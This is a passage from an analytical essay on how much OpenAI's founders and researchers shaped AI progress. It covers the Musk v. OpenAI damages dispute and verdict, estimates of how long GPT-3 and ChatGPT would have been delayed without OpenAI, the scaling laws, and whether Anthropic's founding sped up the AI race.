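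They also complained that Wazzan had ignored every other contributor. He had written that he needed to compare Musk with the others, but he had no figure for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the staff or the other donors. He said the others were in "the piece that's left over". Wazzan credited Musk with recruiting Durk Kingma, a founding researcher who had co-invented a widely used method of training neural networks, but at his deposition Wazzan didn't know who Kingma was.

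At a hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air", according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. But she let him testify. She ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that he had explained his four inputs adequately, and that his choice of them affected how much a jury should believe him, not whether he could testify. She also rejected the complaint about other contributors, citing passages in his report. Wazzan seems to have compared Musk's donations with the total, but not his recruiting or advice with anyone else's.

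In April, in his *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk dropped his claim to any payment for himself and asked the court to return the gains to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI (2026) objected that he was abandoning the only remedy both sides had prepared for, the one Wazzan had calculated.

### What a share of the value can't show

OpenAI's lawyers also objected that Wazzan had left out causation. The judge answered that a damages expert may assume causation and leave other witnesses to prove it. That may be a sensible rule for a court, but a history of OpenAI has to investigate causation, and the estimate only assumes it.

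A share of 50 to 75 per cent is compatible with very different outcomes had Musk not been involved. If another donor would have replaced his money within three months, OpenAI would have lost only three months without him, even though he supplied 60 per cent of the seed funding. If Sutskever would have left Google only for Musk, and the lab needed all four of its founders, it would have failed without Musk, even though his Shapley share would be a quarter.

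Wazzan's range leaves at most half of the value for everyone else. But more than one founder can be indispensable, as in the example of Ann and Ben, so a good case that Musk was indispensable doesn't weaken the case that Sutskever was too.

The estimate also starts from OpenAI's value in 2025, nearly all of which the lab created after Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Its later success is evidence that it could continue without him by then, but not that it could have started without him. A company's value also doesn't measure how much it changed AI. OpenAI could be worth a fortune to its investors even if, without it, another lab would have released something like ChatGPT a year later.

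The 2017 negotiations are more informative than the final percentage. The other founders considered giving Musk a majority stake in a for-profit company, which suggests they thought his money and influence would be hard to replace. They then decided that this would give him too much control.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors were unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, but their role was only advisory. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. NTD's *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk in His Lawsuit Against OpenAI* quotes her as saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

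Musk had filed the lawsuit in August 2024. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that any harm to him had occurred too long before he filed. He had argued that he didn't understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023.

The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had made or broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Nobody had to decide whether Wazzan's percentages were right, because no money was due. Even a victory for Musk would not have settled whether OpenAI would have existed without him, because he could have been deceived whether or not someone else would have funded it.

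Musk immediately said he would appeal the May verdict to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It's unclear whether he has done so. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that summer that xAI had appealed to the same court, but in a separate case in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

### Would Google have had another rival?

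Google already had competitors in AI research in 2015. LeCun was running Facebook's AI laboratory, Ng had moved to the Chinese company Baidu, and Microsoft had a large research division. None of these efforts depended on Musk or Altman. OpenAI differed from them because it was independent and its stated aim was to build AGI. Its founders' influence therefore depends largely on how long it would have taken someone else to start a similar lab.

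If Musk had been the only founder missing, the project would still have had a reasonable chance. Altman had the plan and an organisation to house it. In his June email, he suggested a governing board of himself, Musk and three other technology billionaires, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. None of those three had agreed to pay for anything, but the money was probably available. OpenAI's nonprofit eventually raised about $130 million in donations, less than a third of which was Musk's $38 million, and Vicarious had raised $70 million by January 2015 with much less famous founders.

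Recruiting researchers was the bigger problem. Those with Sutskever's record could earn far more at Google or Facebook, and each had to believe that enough others would join. Musk's reputation made that easier to believe. Without it, Altman and Brockman might have started with a weaker team, or Sutskever might have stayed at Google.

Suppose there was an even chance that the others would have opened the lab anyway about six months late, and that otherwise the wait for a similar lab would have averaged three years. The expected delay is

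$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.75 \text{ years}$$

The delay falls to one year if the chance that they would have gone ahead was 80 per cent, and rises to two and a half years if it was 20 per cent. These chances are guesses, but they make Musk's claim that OpenAI "would not exist" without him look too confident.

Altman's absence might have caused a delay of similar length. Musk had invested in Vicarious and tried to buy DeepMind, so he was already looking for a way into the field, and in 2023 he founded xAI without Altman. By then, though, investors and researchers had seen ChatGPT and knew what to build. In 2015 Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX, so somebody else, perhaps Brockman, would have had to do the daily work of setting up a lab. Brockman was probably easier to replace as a recruiter than Sutskever was as a scientist, because another good recruiter could have asked Bengio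 for the same list of researchers, but very few researchers on that list could have attracted the others.

Removing all four founders is a larger change. Google's lead would still have worried people, and AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 would have drawn more people's attention to AGI. If the chance that someone would start a well-funded independent AGI lab was 30 to 50 per cent a year, the expected wait was between two and three and a half years. The lab would then have opened between late 2017 and the middle of 2019.

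### Would it have been a nonprofit?

Without OpenAI, the laboratory that took its place would probably have been a company. DeepMind and Vicarious, which were founded before OpenAI, were companies, and so were Anthropic and xAI, which were founded after it. A nonprofit AI laboratory was possible, since Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had set up the Allen Institute for AI in 2014, but that institute did not set out to build AGI. Other charities studied the dangers of AGI without trying to build it. OpenAI was the only nonprofit of any real size that tried to build AGI.

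Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and specifically chose not to. But Altman had already proposed that a foundation own the technology, and in November 2015 Musk emailed him that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Two years later, when the founders realised that AGI would need more money than donors were likely to give, Musk suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow".

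All four founders therefore chose the nonprofit form and later considered leaving it. The form helped them recruit, because a new lab couldn't match Google's salaries but could offer researchers the chance to work for the public. The founders knew how much this helped. In 2017, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*, Musk wrote that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the "moral high ground" when they explained a change of structure. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground the lab's "biggest tool".

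Another group would have had the same reasons to start as a charity and to give up that status once computing became too expensive. A replacement founded before 2020 would have had perhaps a one-in-four chance of being a nonprofit. The four founders probably had more effect on OpenAI's legal form than on whether Google would face an independent rival. The nonprofit remained in charge even after the founders no longer agreed about that form. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control, which allowed it to dismiss Altman in 2023.

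## The push to scale language models, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI started without a settled plan for reaching AGI. In its first three years, its researchers taught programs to play the video game Dota 2, worked on a robot hand, and ran a small project on text that few outsiders noticed. By the middle of 2020, text had become the lab's main focus, and it had published GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of the same type. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 was built on, and had far more money. How much influence OpenAI's people had therefore depends on how soon Google, or somebody else, would have decided to build a model as large.

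### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "Marie lost her passport in Rome, so she went to the French", a good model gives "embassy" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself shows which word comes next. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

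The transformer is good at this because, for each position in the text, it scores how relevant every previous word is and draws mostly on the relevant ones. "Passport" can therefore affect the guess of "embassy" from several words away. The older LSTM had to carry everything forward in a limited memory. A transformer can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips. According to IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, adding more layers and weights to a transformer improves its performance.

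### Three models in two years

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The text sizes for GPT-2 and GPT-3 below come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

| Model | Published | Weights | Training text | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | About 0.1 billion | About 7,000 books | About 1 |
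| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes | Tens |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 570 gigabytes | 3,640 |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second. Training GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

People also began to use the models differently. GPT-1 needed extra training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could type a few worked examples and a new question, and the model would often continue the pattern with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on dozens of tasks. GPT-2 had answered 4 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 29.9 per cent after seeing some examples. On a trivia quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples,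 68 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several.

Very little of this came from new design ideas. Brown and colleagues describe their method as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the text and the length of training. OpenAI's contribution in 2020 was therefore mostly the decision to build GPT-3 and the engineering that made it work.

### Who did what at OpenAI

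Thirty-one people signed the GPT-3 paper, which lists what each of them contributed. Five of them bear most on the question of replaceability:

- Alec Radford started the series. He gave the transformer books instead of translations and had it predict the next word. He also showed, with GPT-2, that a language model could pick up a task from its prompt.
- Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling this kind of model, and advised Radford and others.
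- Dario Amodei designed and led the research on GPT-3. He also worked on the training code himself.
- Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, predicted with Sam McCandlish that a giant language model would keep improving. They used scaling laws to decide how large to make the model and how much text to give it.
- Tom Brown, the first author, built much of the training system and ran the main experiments, along with Benjamin Mann and Nick Ryder.

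People who recount this history tend to single out one person. Big Technology reports that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao gives Sutskever most of the credit for OpenAI's belief in scaling, and IBM's article on her work calls Brockman "the engineering mind" who made it happen. These accounts are compatible, because Sutskever could have supplied the belief in scaling, Amodei the leadership and Brockman the engineering.

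Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) has the fullest account of OpenAI's decision to scale up its language models. Amodei became interested in language models partly through his work on safety. He wanted to try RLHF on something more like a conversation than a video game, and GPT-1 was too weak for that. After GPT-2 he began to think that larger language models might be the fastest way to AGI. Microsoft, which had just invested in OpenAI, was about to deliver a computer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for scaling up more gradually, but Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him.

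Amodei's stated reason for building the model was that a lead over other labs would give OpenAI time to make it safe before release. He and his colleagues expected another company to do the same soon. This expectation is better evidence than a later recollection would be, because they held it before anyone knew the outcome. However, they wanted to build the model, which may have made them more inclined to believe that another company would.

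### The scaling law

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a transformer's error falls as it grows. The error, called the loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. For a model with $N$ weights and plenty of text to train on, they found

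$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c = 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, whatever size the model was to begin with. For a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, the formula gives

$$L = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{1.5 \times 10^{9}}\right)^{0.076} \approx 2.30$$

A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the right word a probability of about $e^{-2.30}$, or 10 per cent. With 175 billion weights, the loss falls to 1.60 and the probability rises to 20 per cent. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues had tested had 1.5 billion weights, so someone planning GPT-3 could use the formula to estimate the loss of a model more than a hundred times larger. They couldn't use it to predict that the larger model would answer trivia questions or learn from examples. Kaplan and colleagues noted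 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability.

They found similar formulas for text and for compute. They also calculated that a lab with ten times more compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. DeepMind's researchers corrected this advice in 2022, when they trained a model called Chinchilla and concluded that size and text should grow at the same rate, to about 20 tokens for each weight. Researchers were still working out why the two results differed in 2024 (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*). By DeepMind's rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute was a model with about 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text, over three times as much as GPT-3 was trained on. A rival could therefore have matched GPT-3 with a much smaller model, so comparing sizes alone exaggerates OpenAI's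 lead.

### The same pattern at Baidu in 2017

The Chinese company Baidu had published the basic regularity two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger samples of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips, spread over many chips at once. In every case the error followed the form

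$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

where $m$ is the amount of training data. For models that predict words, $\beta$ was about −0.066, so each doubling of the text cut the error by about 4.4 per cent. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it any steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that their results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling", which is close to what OpenAI went on to do.

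Kaplan and colleagues cited the Baidu paper as perhaps the closest work to their own. They had gone further by using transformers and far more text, and by working out how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had themselves pointed to a 2001 study in which results on a simpler language task seemed to follow the same kind of curve. At MIT, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a formula in 2019 for how performance depends on both model size and data. Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), names the Baidu paper as the most relevant to his work. Without Kaplan and McCandlish, people would still have known by 2020 that models improve predictably as they get larger.

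The groups were not fully independent. Amodei had worked at Baidu before he joined OpenAI, and his speech recognition research there, which Hestness and colleagues cite, already showed this kind of curve. Of Baidu's researchers, Mostofa Patwary went to Nvidia and worked on Megatron-LM, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google and helped build T5, and Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI. So by 2020, people who knew the result first-hand were working at three of the organisations building the largest models.

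Baidu did not build a model like GPT-3. Its researchers found their language results promising but also worrying, because error fell so slowly as training data grew that models would need far more data to improve much. As with Werbos's thesis on backpropagation, publishing the result was not enough to get people to act on it.

### What other labs built before and after

| Model | Builder | Published | Weights (billions) | Had its builders seen GPT-3? |
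| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 | No, only GPT-2 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 | No, only GPT-2 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 | No, only GPT-2 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 | No, only GPT-2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | – |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 | Yes |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 | Yes |
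| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | Yes |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | Yes |

Everyone who later built a model of GPT-3's size had already read about it, so the 11 months until PanGu-α and the 15 months until Jurassic-1 show only how long others took to follow. Those intervals are also based on publication dates, which can come long after training. DeepMind had apparently trained Gopher about a year before announcing it. At a meeting about GPT-3 held by OpenAI and Stanford in October 2020, participants suggested that the developers of such models might have a lead of only six to nine months.

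The closest thing to an independent rival to GPT-3 is probably LaMDA, a chatbot that Google announced in May 2021. It had 137 billion weights and grew out of Meena, which Google built before GPT-3 appeared. But LaMDA's builders had a year to learn from OpenAI, and nobody knows how large they would have made it otherwise.

### The case that conviction mattered

Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that nobody else would have done what OpenAI did when it did. Wink (2025), in notes with the same title, quotes her conclusion that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". She thinks OpenAI's work depended on its rich founders, its unusual beliefs about AGI and Altman's talent for raising money. In her account, no other company put "unqualified sums" into scaling until it had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

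Her best evidence is what Google did after GPT-3 came out. Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had used their invention to get ahead. Dean, who then ran Google Research, proposed in an internal presentation that its separate teams pool their chips and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Dean also told the Latent Space podcast that he had written a one-page memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources", though the memo may have been a later attempt. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, and Pichai said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). If Google wouldn't pool its chips after seeing GPT-3, it probably wouldn't have done so earlier with less evidence.

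The other large companies were not much keener. Hao reports that Facebook's leaders weren't interested when researchers there asked for the means to build large language models. LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, thought that scaling alone would soon reach its limits. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had come from OpenAI in October 2019, circulated a memo in favour of scaling, and GPT-3 led the lab to give this work more resources.

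Hao also spoke to a Chinese AI researcher, who told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without explaining clearly what it would look like and what it was for. Chinese companies and investors invested heavily in very large models only after ChatGPT showed that there were customers. The argument is plausible for a lab like OpenAI. It is less convincing for a single model, because GPT-3 cost far less than $1 billion to train and Huawei built a model of about the same size within a year of GPT-3's publication. Chinese firms could clearly pay for a model like GPT-3, but they may not have been willing to be the first to build one.

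One critic of the labs, in a forum essay about Amodei's circle, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by "at least a few years". The writer argues that no other company was ready to train transformers on so much text and that Google held back from using copyrighted material. The writer says the essay isn't a balanced analysis, and it doesn't estimate how close each rival was.

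Google was willing to train language models on large amounts of web text. It trained T5 on about 750 gigabytes of text from ordinary web pages, which is more than GPT-3 had. Brown and colleagues calculate that T5 processed about a trillion tokens in training, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Google was more restrained with some other sources. According to Wink's notes, OpenAI transcribed YouTube videos for later models, while Google's standards kept it from doing the same, even though it owns YouTube.

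Hao's broader claim also needs qualifying. Google published PaLM seven months before ChatGPT came out, and PaLM took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Google was therefore already spending heavily on scale before ChatGPT alarmed the company, but after GPT-3 had shown how much scale could improve language models.

### The case that others were on the same course

Language models were already growing very fast. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" towards larger ones after the success of BERT, which Google published in October 2018. BERT had about 0.3 billion weights, and sixteen months later Turing-NLG had 17 billion. Without counting OpenAI's models, size had doubled about every 2.7 months. At that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion weights in about November 2020, six months after GPT-3.

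Measured by compute, the lead is even smaller. By Brown and colleagues' figures, the largest version of BERT took $5.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to train, and T5 took $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ a year later, a 62-fold increase. GPT-3 took 9.5 times as much as T5, an increase that would have taken six and a half months at the same rate of growth. GPT-3 came out seven months after T5, almost exactly on the trend.

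This trend had lasted only a year or so, and the companies in it were partly responding to OpenAI. BERT cited GPT-1, and Nvidia's 8-billion-weight model was an enlarged GPT-2. The growth had also been cheap until then. If every lab had rented the same Nvidia chips at $1.50 an hour and got 30 trillion calculations a second from each, BERT would have cost about $7,000 to train, T5 about $460,000 and GPT-3 about $4.4 million. Another year of 62-fold growth would have led to a model costing $270 million. A research team can often spend a few thousand dollars without asking anyone, but it needs senior people's approval to spend millions, so the trend would probably have slowed at about the point where training a model required that approval.

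Some people at Google were pushing for larger language models. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, and Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast, credits him with inventing or co-inventing the main designs behind modern language models. He had been building larger ones for years. In 2016 he and his colleagues built an LSTM language model with more than a billion weights. In 2017 they built a network with more than 100 billion weights, which limited computation by using only a small fraction of them for each word. In January 2018, five months before GPT-1, he was part of a Google team that trained a transformer to write text one word at a time, in essentially the form that OpenAI used.

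After Google built Meena, Shazeer reportedly circulated a memo called "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted that language models would become part of everyday life and take up much of the world's computing power. In June 2020 he and others at Google described a translation model with 600 billion weights, again using only some of them at a time. They must have begun that work before the GPT-3 paper came out. Researchers at Google were therefore already pursuing large models, and Shazeer didn't need Amodei or Sutskever to persuade him of the idea.

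But Google's leaders turned down people as senior as Dean and as accomplished as Shazeer, which weakens the case that the founders of OpenAI were replaceable. Several people at Google had the idea of scaling language models, and several believed in it, but none of them could commit the company's chips to it. At OpenAI, the people in charge believed in scaling. That difference might have lasted some time, since Google had a profitable search business to protect and many teams competing for the same machines.

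### What it would have cost a cautious firm

GPT-3 was cheap for a company of Google's size, so the expense could not have held Google back for long. The $4.4 million for the final training run leaves out mistakes and salaries. OpenAI could not easily afford mistakes, and after a bug let some test questions into the training text, Brown and colleagues decided that retraining the model would cost too much. If half of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors had worked on it full-time for a year, at $500,000 each, their pay would have come to nearly $8 million. A reasonable guess for the whole project is $10 million to $20 million, or at most about 3 per cent of DeepMind's loss for 2018, which Google covered.

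A cautious firm could also have trained small models first and checked that the loss fell as the formula predicted before paying for the large one. Besides GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models, with 0.1 billion to 13 billion weights. Training all seven took about 14 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3, and would have cost about $600,000 at the same prices.

Scaling more cautiously would mainly have taken more time. The gap in compute between T5 and GPT-3 was two steps of about threefold each. If a firm had spent six months on each step, training a model, studying it and getting approval for the next, it would have needed a year. The extra intermediate model would have added about $1.4 million to the cost. This is roughly the gradual approach that some of OpenAI's researchers preferred. It would have given outsiders more warning of what was coming, and any of the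 large companies could have afforded it.

But a firm might also worry about copyright, or about a chatbot that insulted its customers and got facts wrong. The cost of training doesn't include these risks, which were larger for Google than for a small lab with no reputation to lose. However, they were better reasons not to release a model than not to build one. Google, for example, built the chatbot Meena but didn't release it to the public.

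### How long the gap would have been

If OpenAI had published GPT-2 but never attempted GPT-3, Google Brain, DeepMind and Microsoft would still each have had the money, the chips and some staff who wanted to build larger models in early 2020. If each had a 20 to 30 per cent chance a year of approving such a project, the expected wait for the first approval would have been between 1.1 and 1.7 years. Building the model might have taken another six months. If shared doubts among their leaders had lowered each lab's chance to 10 per cent a year, the expected total would have been nearly four years.

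Falling costs make a long wait less likely, because a project that needed an executive's approval in 2020 became easier to approve each year afterwards. LaMDA also suggests a shorter wait, since Google might well have kept enlarging Meena anyway. A model as capable as GPT-3 would probably have come one to three years later, most likely about two, around the middle of 2022.

If OpenAI had never existed, the delay would have been longer, because Nvidia and Microsoft would have had no GPT-2 to enlarge. But Google would still have had the transformer, BERT and Shazeer, so two to four years is a reasonable estimate. The forum writer's "few years" falls within this range, but "at least" is too strong. The writer was also estimating when a product like ChatGPT would appear, which depended on some company being willing to release it.

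If another lab would have built a model like GPT-3 by the middle of 2022, then losing any one person at OpenAI could not have delayed it by more than about two years. Losing Amodei would probably have delayed it by less than that. His more cautious colleagues might have won the argument, and OpenAI might then have reached the same size about a year later. Without Kaplan, OpenAI would still have had Baidu's result and the success of GPT-2 to go on, so the delay would probably have been a few months. Brown shared his engineering work with several others who could have taken over most of it.

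Radford's and Sutskever's influence is harder to judge because it was greatest before there was a project to measure. If Radford had not trained a transformer on books in 2018, OpenAI might have spent another year or more on games and robots. BERT would have drawn OpenAI's attention to language four months later, but BERT fills in missing words and isn't suited to writing text. Sutskever's belief in scaling affected what the lab was willing to try, and he might have been the only senior person there who held it so early. Shazeer held much the same belief at Google, but he did not set the company's direction.

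## Anthropic, ChatGPT and the race that followed

The team that built GPT-3 broke up within a year. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues left with him. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which built the same kind of language model and promised to put safety first. By the spring of 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all had chatbots on the market. Some people who worried about the pace of AI development blamed OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT. Others blamed Anthropic for giving OpenAI a competitor, or safety researchers for developing RLHF, which made chatbots good enough to sell.

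### Why the group left OpenAI

Benjamin Mann helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he says the group that left felt that safety "wasn't the top priority" at OpenAI. He recalls Altman describing three tribes inside the company, for safety, research and start-up business, which had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong way to run an organisation whose stated mission was to make AGI safe.

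Other accounts give more weight to personal quarrels. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, Amodei lost trust in some of OpenAI's leaders in 2017 and 2018, argued over control of the language projects and credit for them, and then repeatedly felt sidelined. Hao reports complaints that Altman let people think they had a say when he had already made up his mind. She concludes that Amodei cared about safety but also wanted more control over how AI developed.

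If Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly over safety, they would probably have left any lab with the same commercial plans. But if the quarrel was mostly personal, a manager they trusted might have persuaded them to stay, in which case Anthropic would not exist.

They also felt they had to hurry. One of them told Hao that, because of the scaling laws, the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, and a group that waited a few years might not be able to afford to compete.

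### The case for a safety-minded lab at the frontier

Anthropic's founders thought that advanced AI might be catastrophic, and they built it anyway. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In one of them, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles.
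- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want convincing evidence, which probably has to come from large models.

Anthropic acknowledged that this created a difficult trade-off. Safety research that needs leading models can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe, but a lab that is too cautious will end up studying obsolete systems. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research that only made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

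The four reasons explain why safety researchers need access to leading models, but not why they must own the company that trains them. Anthropic's answer is that the work requires an institution that both handles large models and puts safety first. Its founders had just left a lab that, in their view, handled large models but didn't put safety first.

### From the first Claude to Google DeepMind

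Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo writes that the company's staff of about 50 were in awe of what they had made. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he kept it private. According to NDTV, he later said he had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

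| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Spring to summer 2022 | Anthropic trains Claude and keeps it private |
| August 2022 | Meta releases BlenderBot 3; OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's managers declare a "code red" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to put about $10 billion more into OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
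| 21 March 2023 | Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to the public |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind |
| July 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 |

Selected partners and researchers had access to Claude before March 2023; Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* dates their first access to late 2022. Anthropic had waited for another company to deploy a model first. When it explained the delay in March, it said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

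### Whether ChatGPT started the race

Companies had been competing to build larger language models since GPT-3 came out, but until late 2022 the biggest companies mostly kept their models in-house or sold them to software developers. The release of ChatGPT started a competition to offer chatbots to the general public.

Google is the best evidence for this. Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had announced 22 months earlier. Google therefore had most of what it needed long before ChatGPT, and the change in December 2022 was in its managers' willingness to take the risk. It also merged its two laboratories, although after GPT-3 it had ignored Dean's advice to pool their chips. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* adds that China's technology companies hurried to build their own chatbots. Capelouto (2023), in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, describes an "arms race" among the large companies,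 the phrase Amodei used for what he had hoped to avoid.

OpenAI's staff did not expect any of this. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a Forbes article in which Brockman recalls that "none of us were that enamored" by ChatGPT. OpenAI had nearly decided against releasing it. Willison (2023) quotes an Atlantic report that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Altman and his colleagues clearly caused the release, but they can't have chosen to start a race in the way they chose to build GPT-3.

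Releasing a public chatbot was not enough by itself to start the race. According to *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, Meta released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and LeCun thought it flopped because it was boring. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," he said. For example, it changed the subject when a user mentioned religion. In September 2022, Shazeer's new company, Character.AI, opened a service for chatting with invented characters. The service found users but did not alarm Google.

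How much time OpenAI saved by releasing ChatGPT depends on what it would have done instead. If it had skipped ChatGPT and released GPT-4 on the same date, the public contest would have started three and a half months later. If it had kept selling its models only to developers, as it had since 2020, the first hit would most likely have come from Anthropic, Meta or Character.AI, which all had working chatbots. A delay of six to eighteen months seems a reasonable estimate in that case, since Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first and the other two had not yet found a product that did useful work. If OpenAI had never existed, the delay would have been longer than the two to four years already estimated for GPT-3, because another company would have had to be willing to release a chatbot as well as able to build one.

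So OpenAI's release of ChatGPT did start the public race, but cancelling that one launch would have delayed it only briefly. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* is rightly cautious in saying that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

### The case that Anthropic sped things up

The fullest argument against Anthropic is in an admittedly one-sided forum essay on Amodei's circle. The writer thinks the founders acted as moderate accelerationists, people who speed up AI while giving safety as the reason. They had already enlarged the GPT models and published the scaling laws, which showed competitors where to spend their money, before they started another company that had to keep up with the leaders to survive. The writer sees a pattern in which founders who distrust the existing labs start a new one with the safety community's support, and it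 soon behaves much like the others.

The essay then contrasts Anthropic's early restraint with what it did later. In the spring of 2023 Anthropic told investors it would spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. That May it offered a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times the limit of OpenAI's longest version of GPT-4. In 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers preferred to its rivals, and an early agent that could operate a computer. The writer concedes that none of these was a major advance on what others had and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but argues that it has still been reckless.

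The investment plan is weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds. Anthropic expected the new model to need about $10^{25}$ FLOP. PaLM, which Google had published a year earlier, took about a quarter as much ($2.5 \times 10^{24}$). Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly twice Anthropic's figure, so Anthropic was trying to catch up.

In 2023 a commenter on another forum guessed that Anthropic had caused two significant new features in the previous nine months and had brought AI forward by three to five months. Most of this estimate came from their belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. They thought Google had not been a serious competitor since ChatGPT came out, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken its time. Each new feature also put pressure on the other labs to find something new. The commenter expected the effect to grow,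 because earlier products bring earlier investment, more demand for chips and more researchers.

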